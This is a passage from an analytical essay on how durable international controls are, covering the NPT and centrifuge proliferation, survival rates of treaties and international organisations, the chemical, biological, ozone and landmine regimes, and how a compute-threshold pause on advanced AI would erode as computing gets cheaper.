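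| 2007–2026 | None | None |

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Kazakhstan's arsenal had been the world's fourth-largest, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). But Moscow had kept the launch codes, so the arsenal was not a working deterrent for Kazakhstan. Several other countries, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, dropped their weapons programmes before they had a bomb.

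Between 1964 and 2006, a new nuclear state appeared about every eight years, but none has appeared in the twenty years since. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of such a gap would be only about 9%. The rate has probably fallen, but there are too few cases to be sure.

### A treaty that became permanent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy under inspection, and all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, committed to pursue disarmament. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

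The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and also backed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. By extending the treaty, members without nuclear weapons gave up their strongest means of pressure, because they could no longer let it lapse if the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The extension also keeps the treaty in force even if members disagree at every later review.

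Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

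### Inspections, suppliers, alliances and threats

A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check the declaration by measuring and sampling the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. They aim to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing. For highly enriched uranium, that is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. According to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, an agreement's viability may depend on whether inspectors can detect a significant violation, whether they detect it in time, and how others respond.

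Iraq showed how limited the early inspections were. It ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the outside world learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The controls as a whole grew more in response to crises than through foresight, and Sastry and colleagues describe the result as a patchwork.

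Supplier controls are older than the treaty. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling Brazil gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The National Security Archive (2015), which published the documents on the case, notes that those machines would have needed many years to produce enough material for one bomb. After India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. These controls focus on materials and equipment because a bomb design alone is often not enough to build a weapon.

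Alliances reduce countries' desire for nuclear weapons. A country that expects the United States to defend it has less need for its own, and it could lose that protection by building them. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons work under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s.

Threats work by making it dangerous or expensive to seek nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and governments have imposed sanctions on several suspected weapons programmes. Kaplow (2015) found that countries whose treaty memberships show support for non-proliferation are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Joining treaties may therefore protect a country partly because it reassures potential attackers.

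### How countries built centrifuges

Governments used these methods together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (R. Scott Kemp, 2014) examines whether one of them, supplier controls, could have stopped the spread of the gas centrifuge.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 atoms gather towards the wall. One machine enriches the uranium very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. American studies in 1960 identified running a cascade as one of the main technical problems.

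The basic centrifuge design spread early and partly in the open. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, had worked on it as a captive scientist in the Soviet Union. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, he joined the German firm Degussa in 1956 and realised at a conference the following year how advanced his Soviet team's designs were. He then rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. The head of Iraq's later programme said he got his copy of the report from an Italian on the original distribution list.

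American officials saw the problem that year. According to documents at the National Security Archive, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission advised that secrecy could limit only the latest advances, so exports would need safeguards as well.

Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, using formerly secret American and British studies and his team's interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Australia's programme began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

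*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of such a plant with the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

| | Oak Ridge gaseous-diffusion plant, 1940s | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | Would fit in a school cafeteria |
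| Power | Nearly three times Detroit's electricity use | One diesel generator |
| Cost | – | Perhaps $20 million in 2014 |

The small plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Sandberg considered it lucky that making a bomb required large and costly plants, but that requirement now only partly holds.

Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary countries' engineering skills improved while the machines stayed the same. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the difficult part now is running a research programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at this. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. He concludes that governments should rely less on restricting technology and more on changing what countries want, by reducing threats to their security and making nuclear weapons shameful rather than prestigious.

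He does not want to abolish export controls. They still limit high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and they can worsen the problems of a badly run programme. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that a country without foreign suppliers has to spend time developing machines and fixing problems. Jenkins counts thirteen of twenty countries that built enrichment plants without outside help.

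Some of the countries most determined to have a bomb used foreign technology. Pakistan's programme drew on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Imports presumably saved these countries time, and perhaps some would have failed without them, but using foreign designs does not show that a country needed them. Kemp's independent builders are better evidence of what a country can do without foreign help, although they show only that it can enrich uranium. It would still have to design a weapon and a means of delivering it.

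If Kemp is right about the timing, technical difficulty stopped being the main barrier to building nuclear weapons about forty years ago. The number of nuclear powers has risen by only a few since then, and many capable countries, such as Italy and Sweden, have no bomb. Something else must have held most of them back. Kemp points to their economic and security ties with the United States, and to a norm that the NPT helped to establish.

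### Testing whether the treaty matters

Measuring the treaty's effect is difficult because countries choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews thirteen statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Even a strong correlation between joining the treaty and not seeking nuclear weapons could mislead. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons, while each of the other 20 has a 10% chance of seeking them in any year. All 80 uninterested countries join the treaty, along with five of the interested ones. In an average year, about 0.6% of members and 10% of non-members would seek nuclear weapons, even though the treaty had not changed any country's behavior.

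Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then used this estimate, along with other factors, to match countries inside the treaty in a given year with similar cases outside it. In the invented example, this method would compare interested countries with one another, so the false effect would disappear.

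A large difference between members and non-members remained in the real data. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for a member. They also found that members were less likely to succeed in acquiring them.

Matching can account only for what researchers can observe, however, and governments have good reasons to hide nuclear ambitions. The study overstates the treaty's effect if countries with no secret interest in weapons were more likely to join than their circumstances suggest, and it may understate the effect if some countries joined as cover for a programme. Historians also disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, changing a few dates can alter the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests suggest that a hidden factor would need quite a strong effect to reverse their finding.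 CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

The treaty could plausibly have an effect through its inspections. Neighbours can learn from them that they are not in a race, so each has less reason to start one. Inspections also make it harder for a new government to reverse its predecessor's decision not to build nuclear weapons, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans while it is still too weak to resist sanctions or an attack.

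Kemp's findings and those of Fuhrmann and Lupu are therefore compatible. Kemp shows that denying technology is no longer enough, while Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that treaty membership changes what governments choose to do with technology they could obtain. Together, these findings weaken the idea that a technology must become harder to control as it gets cheaper. But the controls had to influence only governments, which have trade, allies and territory to lose. Such controls would probably work much less well on private groups, which also limits any comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium.

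Even a low yearly rate of pursuing weapons adds up when a treaty has many members. If each of the 186 members outside the five recognised powers had a 1.14% chance of pursuing weapons in a given year, about two would be doing so on average. At 6.65%, about twelve would. Both estimates are too high, because many members have never had any interest in the bomb, but they show why the treaty still needs inspectors and enforcement.

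Jenkins counted nine countries, apparently excluding North Korea, that were known or suspected to have conducted secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says seven of them gave up, by choice or under persuasion, well before they had a weapon. Military force did much to stop the other two, Iraq and Syria.

### The strains of 2025 and 2026

Some of these controls have since weakened. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals.

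Experts disagree about how much the expiry affects countries without nuclear weapons. Some expect agreements between the major powers to influence other countries' decisions about the bomb, while others are less sure (Scheinman 2021). They had already disagreed in the same way when the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed. But the expiry clearly weakens the nuclear powers' claim to be keeping their side of the 1970 bargain. At the opening of the 2026 review conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades.

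Iran presents a more immediate danger. It is an NPT member and says its programme is purely civilian, but it has enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% considered weapons grade. Going from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. If a country at 60% decided to go further, inspectors and other governments would have little time to react.

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes began a wider war, which President Trump said was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. In late May, the Associated Press reported that Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into the sites bombed the previous June.

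Judged by NTI's three factors, the strikes were a forceful response, but they damaged the means of detection. Bombs can destroy centrifuges but not the knowledge of how to make more. If Kemp is right that a basic plant is small and needs no imports, it is even more important that inspectors can account for the material. Airstrikes may delay Iran by years, but other governments will be less certain how long the delay is.

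The strikes may also affect other countries' nuclear decisions. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not been bombed, while Iran was still a member and had no bomb when it was attacked. A government that feels threatened could conclude that membership offers little protection, or that nuclear work that looks like a weapons programme invites an attack. Kemp worried in 2014 that events in Ukraine might lead countries to reconsider the value of nuclear weapons.

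### Three failed reviews

Members review the treaty about every five years. They adopted 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a plan of 64 actions in 2010, but the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without agreement, the last on 22 May.

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. By then negotiators had also removed any expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

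A failed review conference is only modest evidence that the treaty is weakening. Every decision needs consensus, so a few objections can block it. If each of the 130 delegations that attended had an independent 1% chance of refusing a text, there would be only a 27% chance that all of them accepted it. Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005 without the treaty collapsing. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that future ones should stop focusing on such issues.

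Others think the trouble goes deeper. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes divisions among all five recognised nuclear powers in 2026. In Panda, Reif and colleagues (2026), *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?*, Ankit Panda calls the treaty "not broken, but bent". He blames the repeated failures mainly on discord between Russia, the United States and China, but is reassured that members still consider the treaty essential. The review conferences had never before failed three times in a row, which makes his explanation more convincing than one based only on regional disputes.

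### Surviving in law, weakening in practice

New START's last three years are the clearest nuclear example of a control that remained legally in force but lost its effect. The United States and Russia were still bound by its limits, but neither could check the other on site. Iran is another example, because it must still accept inspections as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors cannot reach the bombed sites. The treaty's 1970 disarmament promise also remains in force, even as arsenals start to grow again. The treaty's review conferences have lost influence because members can no longer agree on what should happen next.

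The central promise has lasted better. No new country has acquired a bomb since 2006, though many could have built one. These crude average failure rates therefore depend on which kind of failure one counts.

| What counts as a failure | Cases | Years observed | Failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another country builds a nuclear weapon | 4 since 1970 | 56 | About 7% |
| A member leaves the NPT and builds one | 1 since 1970 | 56 | About 2% |
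| A member builds one while under inspection | 0 since 1970 | 56 | Probably below 5% |
| A country uses one in war | 0 since August 1945 | 81 | Probably below 4% |

The last two rates could be far lower than the limits in the table, but the record is too short to show it. One withdrawal is also too few to give a reliable rate for the second row. If that rate were 2% a year and stayed constant, the chance of another withdrawal within fifty years would be about 63%.

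Nuclear non-proliferation has lasted partly because the world could withstand its failures. Four more countries built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, yet most members continued to comply.

### Signs of failure or recovery

Iran will be an early test of whether nuclear controls can last. If inspectors return and can account for the enriched uranium, the system will have recovered some of its ability to detect cheating. An Iranian withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be the second in the treaty's history. It would do the most damage if neighbouring countries then started weapons programmes, because the treaty works partly by assuring each member that its rivals are not building weapons.

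If Kemp is right that security ties with America help to keep capable allies from building nuclear weapons, a loss of confidence in those ties could lead several of them to reconsider at about the same time. Early signs would include new enrichment plants with no good commercial purpose and restrictions on inspectors. It would be worse still if a country built a bomb under full inspection, since that would break a record that has lasted since 1970.

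A new treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, with inspections, would be good evidence of recovery, while renewed nuclear testing would be evidence of decline. A consensus document at the next Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference would be much weaker evidence of recovery, because members do not always do what they agree to. The first of the 13 steps they adopted in 2000 was to bring the treaty banning all nuclear tests into force soon, and that treaty is still not in force.

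## How often treaties and international bodies fail

Nuclear weapons are only one case, so we cannot tell from them whether eighty years is a long time for an international control to last. Counts of how often international organisations and treaties fail give a rough base rate, although few of them had a task as hard as limiting weapons.

### The deaths of international organisations

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that international organisations almost never die. Each organisation in the study had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

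Governments formally dissolved 58 of these organisations and let the founding treaties of four expire. Another 48 had shown no activity for more than ten years. In most of the other cases some of the work continued, because successors replaced 61 organisations and 40 merged with another body.

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but this figure leaves out the survivors, as Kelly's chart of bans did, so it is not a life expectancy. The share of existing organisations that ended in each decade is a better guide. In the 1940s, 29% ended, which is a failure rate of 3.4% a year by the survival formula.

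| Decade | Share of organisations that ended | Equivalent failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% |
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 2000s | 8% | 0.8% |
| Average, 1910s to 2000s | 17% | 1.9% |

With a 1.9% chance of ending each year, an organisation has about a 15% chance of lasting a century. About half of the organisations that ended neither merged nor had a successor. Counting only those lowers the annual rate to roughly 0.9% and raises the chance of lasting a century to about 40%.

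Organisations vary widely around the average. Of the 24 that governments founded before 1900, fewer than three would have survived to 2015 at the average rate, but 11 did.

### What the survivors had in common

Organisations with worldwide membership lasted much longer than regional ones. European bodies were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Security organisations had about an 80% higher risk than economic ones of ending without a successor or merger, while technical and scientific organisations had about half the risk of economic ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that security organisations deal with high-stakes disputes and lose their purpose when the balance of power changes.

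An international organisation's risk of ending was about 3% lower for each additional member. This may partly be because successful organisations attract members. The First World War provides a better test, because we can compare the organisations' membership before the shock. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 did not survive the war and its aftermath. Those 16 had averaged 7 members, against 14 for the survivors. Nine of the 12 European organisations ended, but only 2 of the 19 technical ones did. The unions that coordinated post and telegraphs between countries are still running.

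Older organisations also seemed less likely to end. The risk was highest in the first three decades and levelled off at about fifty years. A control needs a falling failure rate to last indefinitely, but this pattern may only show that fragile organisations end first. Suppose that half of all organisations have a fixed 4% yearly risk of ending and the other half a fixed 0.5%. The average risk among the survivors falls from 2.25% to about 1% after fifty years, although no organisation has become safer. Age made no difference in the First World War, when the organisations that ended were on average 22 years old in 1914 and the survivors 23.

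Large and important bodies end less often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 such cases since 1815. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, treats outside shocks as a leading cause. This fits the table, in which the worst decades included world wars or the end of the Cold War. A steady rate of 1.9% therefore doesn't describe any actual period well. Organisations tend to fail together, at the times when states most need something to restrain them.

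The 1.9% figure could be too low or too high as a guide to how often controls on a technology fail. It may be too low because an organisation can keep its offices and do almost nothing. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed only in 2012. Other bodies meet regularly while members ignore their rules. The figure may be too high because a ban can outlive the body that administers it, and some bans have no such body. The average also includes groups such as the Union of Banana Exporting Countries, which have little in common with bodies that control weapons. Since security organisations ended more often than most, 1.9% is probably not too high for a body that has to restrain armed rivals.

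### How often states leave treaties

Withdrawal rates measure only how often states openly give up their obligations. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. In most five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of memberships a year. At 0.2% a year, a treaty with 160 members would lose one about every three years.

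Yet of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any members. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many parties, who then leave as a group. Older treaties were more likely to have lost members; 14% of those from 1945 to 1949 had. Many withdrawals are administrative, as when a state leaves an old labour convention because it has joined the revised version. The raw count of withdrawals therefore exaggerates how often states abandon a commitment. It also omits states that stayed in a treaty but broke it.

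Helfer explains that treaties let members leave because states are more willing to join, and to accept demanding terms, if they can get out when things go wrong. But a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in complying. Negotiators have tried many compromises, such as notice periods or a minimum term. Arms control treaties often require a departing state to give its reasons, but usually let it decide whether those reasons are sufficient. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for instance, allowed either party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

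*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, finds that a single member's exit from an international organisation can be inconsequential, but several exits raise the risk that the organisation will die. When the dominant power in a region leaves, the shock can prompt reforms that make the organisation stronger.

### Why there are so few arms treaties to count

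According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, states have made only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling, because two rivals who both arm often end up no safer and much poorer. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman respond that enough inspection would remove this fear. They argue that states refuse such inspection because it reveals too much. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

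They set this out in a model of one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the most the state could lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from having the new weapon instead of being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The bracket on the left is the chance that the deal ends, either because the weapon appears or because monitors catch the work in time.

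If S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, monitors need to detect at least 44% of attempts to deter cheating on a weapon that has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. For a faster weapon with a 15% chance, they need to detect 76%. If any inspection that detects more than 60% would also reveal enough to tempt the monitoring state to attack, a deal is possible for the slower weapon but not for the faster one. A deal on the faster weapon would require a way to inspect that reveals less, and more goodwill or better drafting would not be enough.

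Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. His fear of the inspectors was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated their teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

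Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain opposed inspections for fear of revealing how far its military stocks had run down. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count by satellite. They agreed to inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after limiting inspectors' access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

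Coe and Vaynman explain persuasively why inspections are so contentious, but some of the failures they blame on inspection might have happened anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical details of verification matter. Vaynman's own book adds that rivals become more willing to take a risk when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other's intentions.

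If they are even partly right, survival statistics for existing treaties overstate how long controls that states have not yet managed to agree on would last. Most existing treaties were easy to monitor or demanded little. A control on something small, fast to build and useful to civilians would face a harder problem from the start than the average treaty ever did.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and almost every state has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the chemical industry and watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The convention also addresses the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe by letting a state cover sensitive equipment during an inspection if it can show by other means that it is complying.

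The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop states from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and later attacked its own people with sarin and chlorine. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, and less than six months later somebody used the Russian-made nerve agent Novichok in an English city. In its October 2026 *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office accused Russia of that attack, of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

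Inspectors can easily see thousands of tonnes of gas in bunkers, but a murder needs less than a gram, so the convention has done well against the large arsenals that armies would need for a war and badly against small secret stocks. Members have also struggled to punish a powerful offender. Britain responded in July 2026 by imposing sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The system still works against weaker states or new governments. Syria began to cooperate after the Assad regime fell, and 42 more munitions were destroyed there in August 2026.

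### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for two decades. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said the inspections would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Both complaints fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, since a biological weapons laboratory is small and looks much like a vaccine laboratory. The convention fits the theory less well, because states signed it although nobody could check compliance. Perhaps they thought they were giving up little, because they saw little military use for the weapons.

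In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification is one of the group's subjects. Their next review conference is due by 2027. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) said the convention faced "a defining test". The scope of new measures was still under debate that November, when Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argued that they should cover threats to agriculture and military equipment, as well as risks that AI makes worse.

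Nobody can say how well the Biological Weapons Convention has worked. No state has openly used biological weapons since it took effect in 1975, but that would also be true if several states were secretly keeping them.

### Ozone and CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although the protocol had banned nearly all production from 2010. They later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. China's government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

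Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of members detecting a breach and ending it. Anyone with good instruments can detect chemicals that leak into the air, so nobody had to let inspectors in, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off never arose. China also had little reason to defend the violators, because legal substitutes existed and the gas gave it no military advantage. But the breach lasted about six years before scientists reported it. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but six years would be far too long if the banned product were an engineered virus.

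### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids anti-personnel mines, and members have destroyed tens of millions of them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members on NATO's eastern flank decided they might need mines to defend themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They followed the treaty's rules for withdrawal, which caused little delay because they require only six months' notice and, as Helfer notes, a full explanation.

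Five of about 165 members, or 3%, left within three months. Going by Helfer's figures, well under 1% would normally leave in a whole year. However, all five left for the same reason, and most other members do not border Russia. Norway does, and it stayed. The treaty will probably survive as a ban for states that feel safe without mines. That is a much weaker control than its founders wanted, because a ban on a weapon matters most for states that expect to fight.

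The treaty also bars a member from completing its withdrawal while it is at war. This clause did not keep Ukraine under the ban, because Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing.

| Control | How others can detect a breach | What has helped it | What has weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Inspections, and laboratory tests after an attack | Large stockpiles are hard to hide | Small stocks are easy to hide, and powerful offenders escape punishment |
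| Biological weapons | No agreed system | Little open demand from armies | Secret programmes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Air samples taken anywhere | Legal substitutes and no military value | Illegal production, found after years |
| Anti-personnel mines | Members' reports and outside observers | Stigma, and members at peace | A new military threat |

### Which design features help a control last

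Wide membership is the factor with the best statistical support for a link to survival. The link held across two centuries and also during the First World War, when members had joined before the crisis. But membership wasn't assigned at random, so the link may not be causal. A control on weapons also gains little from a hundred members if the few states able to build them stay out.

The ozone case and the naval and satellite agreements that Coe and Vaynman describe are also good evidence that monitoring from outside a country's borders helps states reach an agreement and notice secret breaches. But it does not stop states from leaving openly. Spies could count battleships throughout the 1930s, but Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits once their politics changed.

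A treaty's success seems to depend at least as much on low demand for what it bans as on any of its clauses. Negotiators can sometimes lower demand by paying for substitutes, as the ozone treaty's members did for poorer countries. States that wanted mines to defend against a Russian invasion had no substitute available.

The case for strict exit clauses is mostly theoretical. Helfer gives good reasons why they might help and equally good reasons why they might deter states from joining or push them into breaking the rules. Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better sensors and more open societies would make inspection less dangerous, but they offer these mainly as predictions for others to test. Iraq's experience shows how easily a rival can undermine inspectors' neutrality. It is also unsettled whether a control becomes less likely to fail as it ages, because failure rates would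 fall with age anyway if the weak controls failed early. To settle this, researchers would need to follow similar controls over time and record why states kept or left them, but the treaty databases that Helfer used rarely give a state's reasons.

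## Whether a pause on advanced AI could hold as computing gets cheaper

A pause on advanced AI would cover an activity that gets easier every year, whereas the treaties on gas, mines and battleships covered objects that changed slowly. Developers create an AI model by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The simplest rule for a pause forbids runs above a fixed number of FLOP, since large runs need thousands of chips, which inspectors can count.

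Such a limit weakens over time. As chips improve, a forbidden training run costs less and fits into a smaller building. As factories make more chips, anyone who breaks the agreement starts with more computing power. Researchers also find better methods, known as algorithmic progress, that reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a developer can obey the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent.

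### The agreement MIRI proposes

In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against building superintelligence until people can do it safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

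The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Two models released in 2025 exceeded the limit: DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could legally repeat those runs, although people could keep using existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 "H100-equivalents" together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A newer chip three times as fast would count as three H100-equivalents. Governments would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check what they were computing.

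Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The coalition would therefore keep chips and chip-making equipment from countries that stayed out. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

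The halt would end when a condition is met instead of on a set date, and it could last decades. One possible condition is that researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They admit that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist yet.

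### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

Scher and colleagues, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), say the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold a year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take a hundredth as much, 10^22 FLOP, in about 4.2 years. A developer could then train a model as capable as those the treaty bans today in a run small enough to need no approval. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the same drop would take only 2.6 years.

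The limit on chips would weaken too. At a threefold yearly pace, about five chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single chip could do it after two and a half years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What takes 10^24 FLOP today takes 10^22 after | One chip does the work of 16 after |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
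| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but it would soon be regulating ordinary equipment. If the limit had to fall threefold each year, after five years the coalition would have to ban training runs above about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a single chip could finish a run of that size in about seven weeks. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

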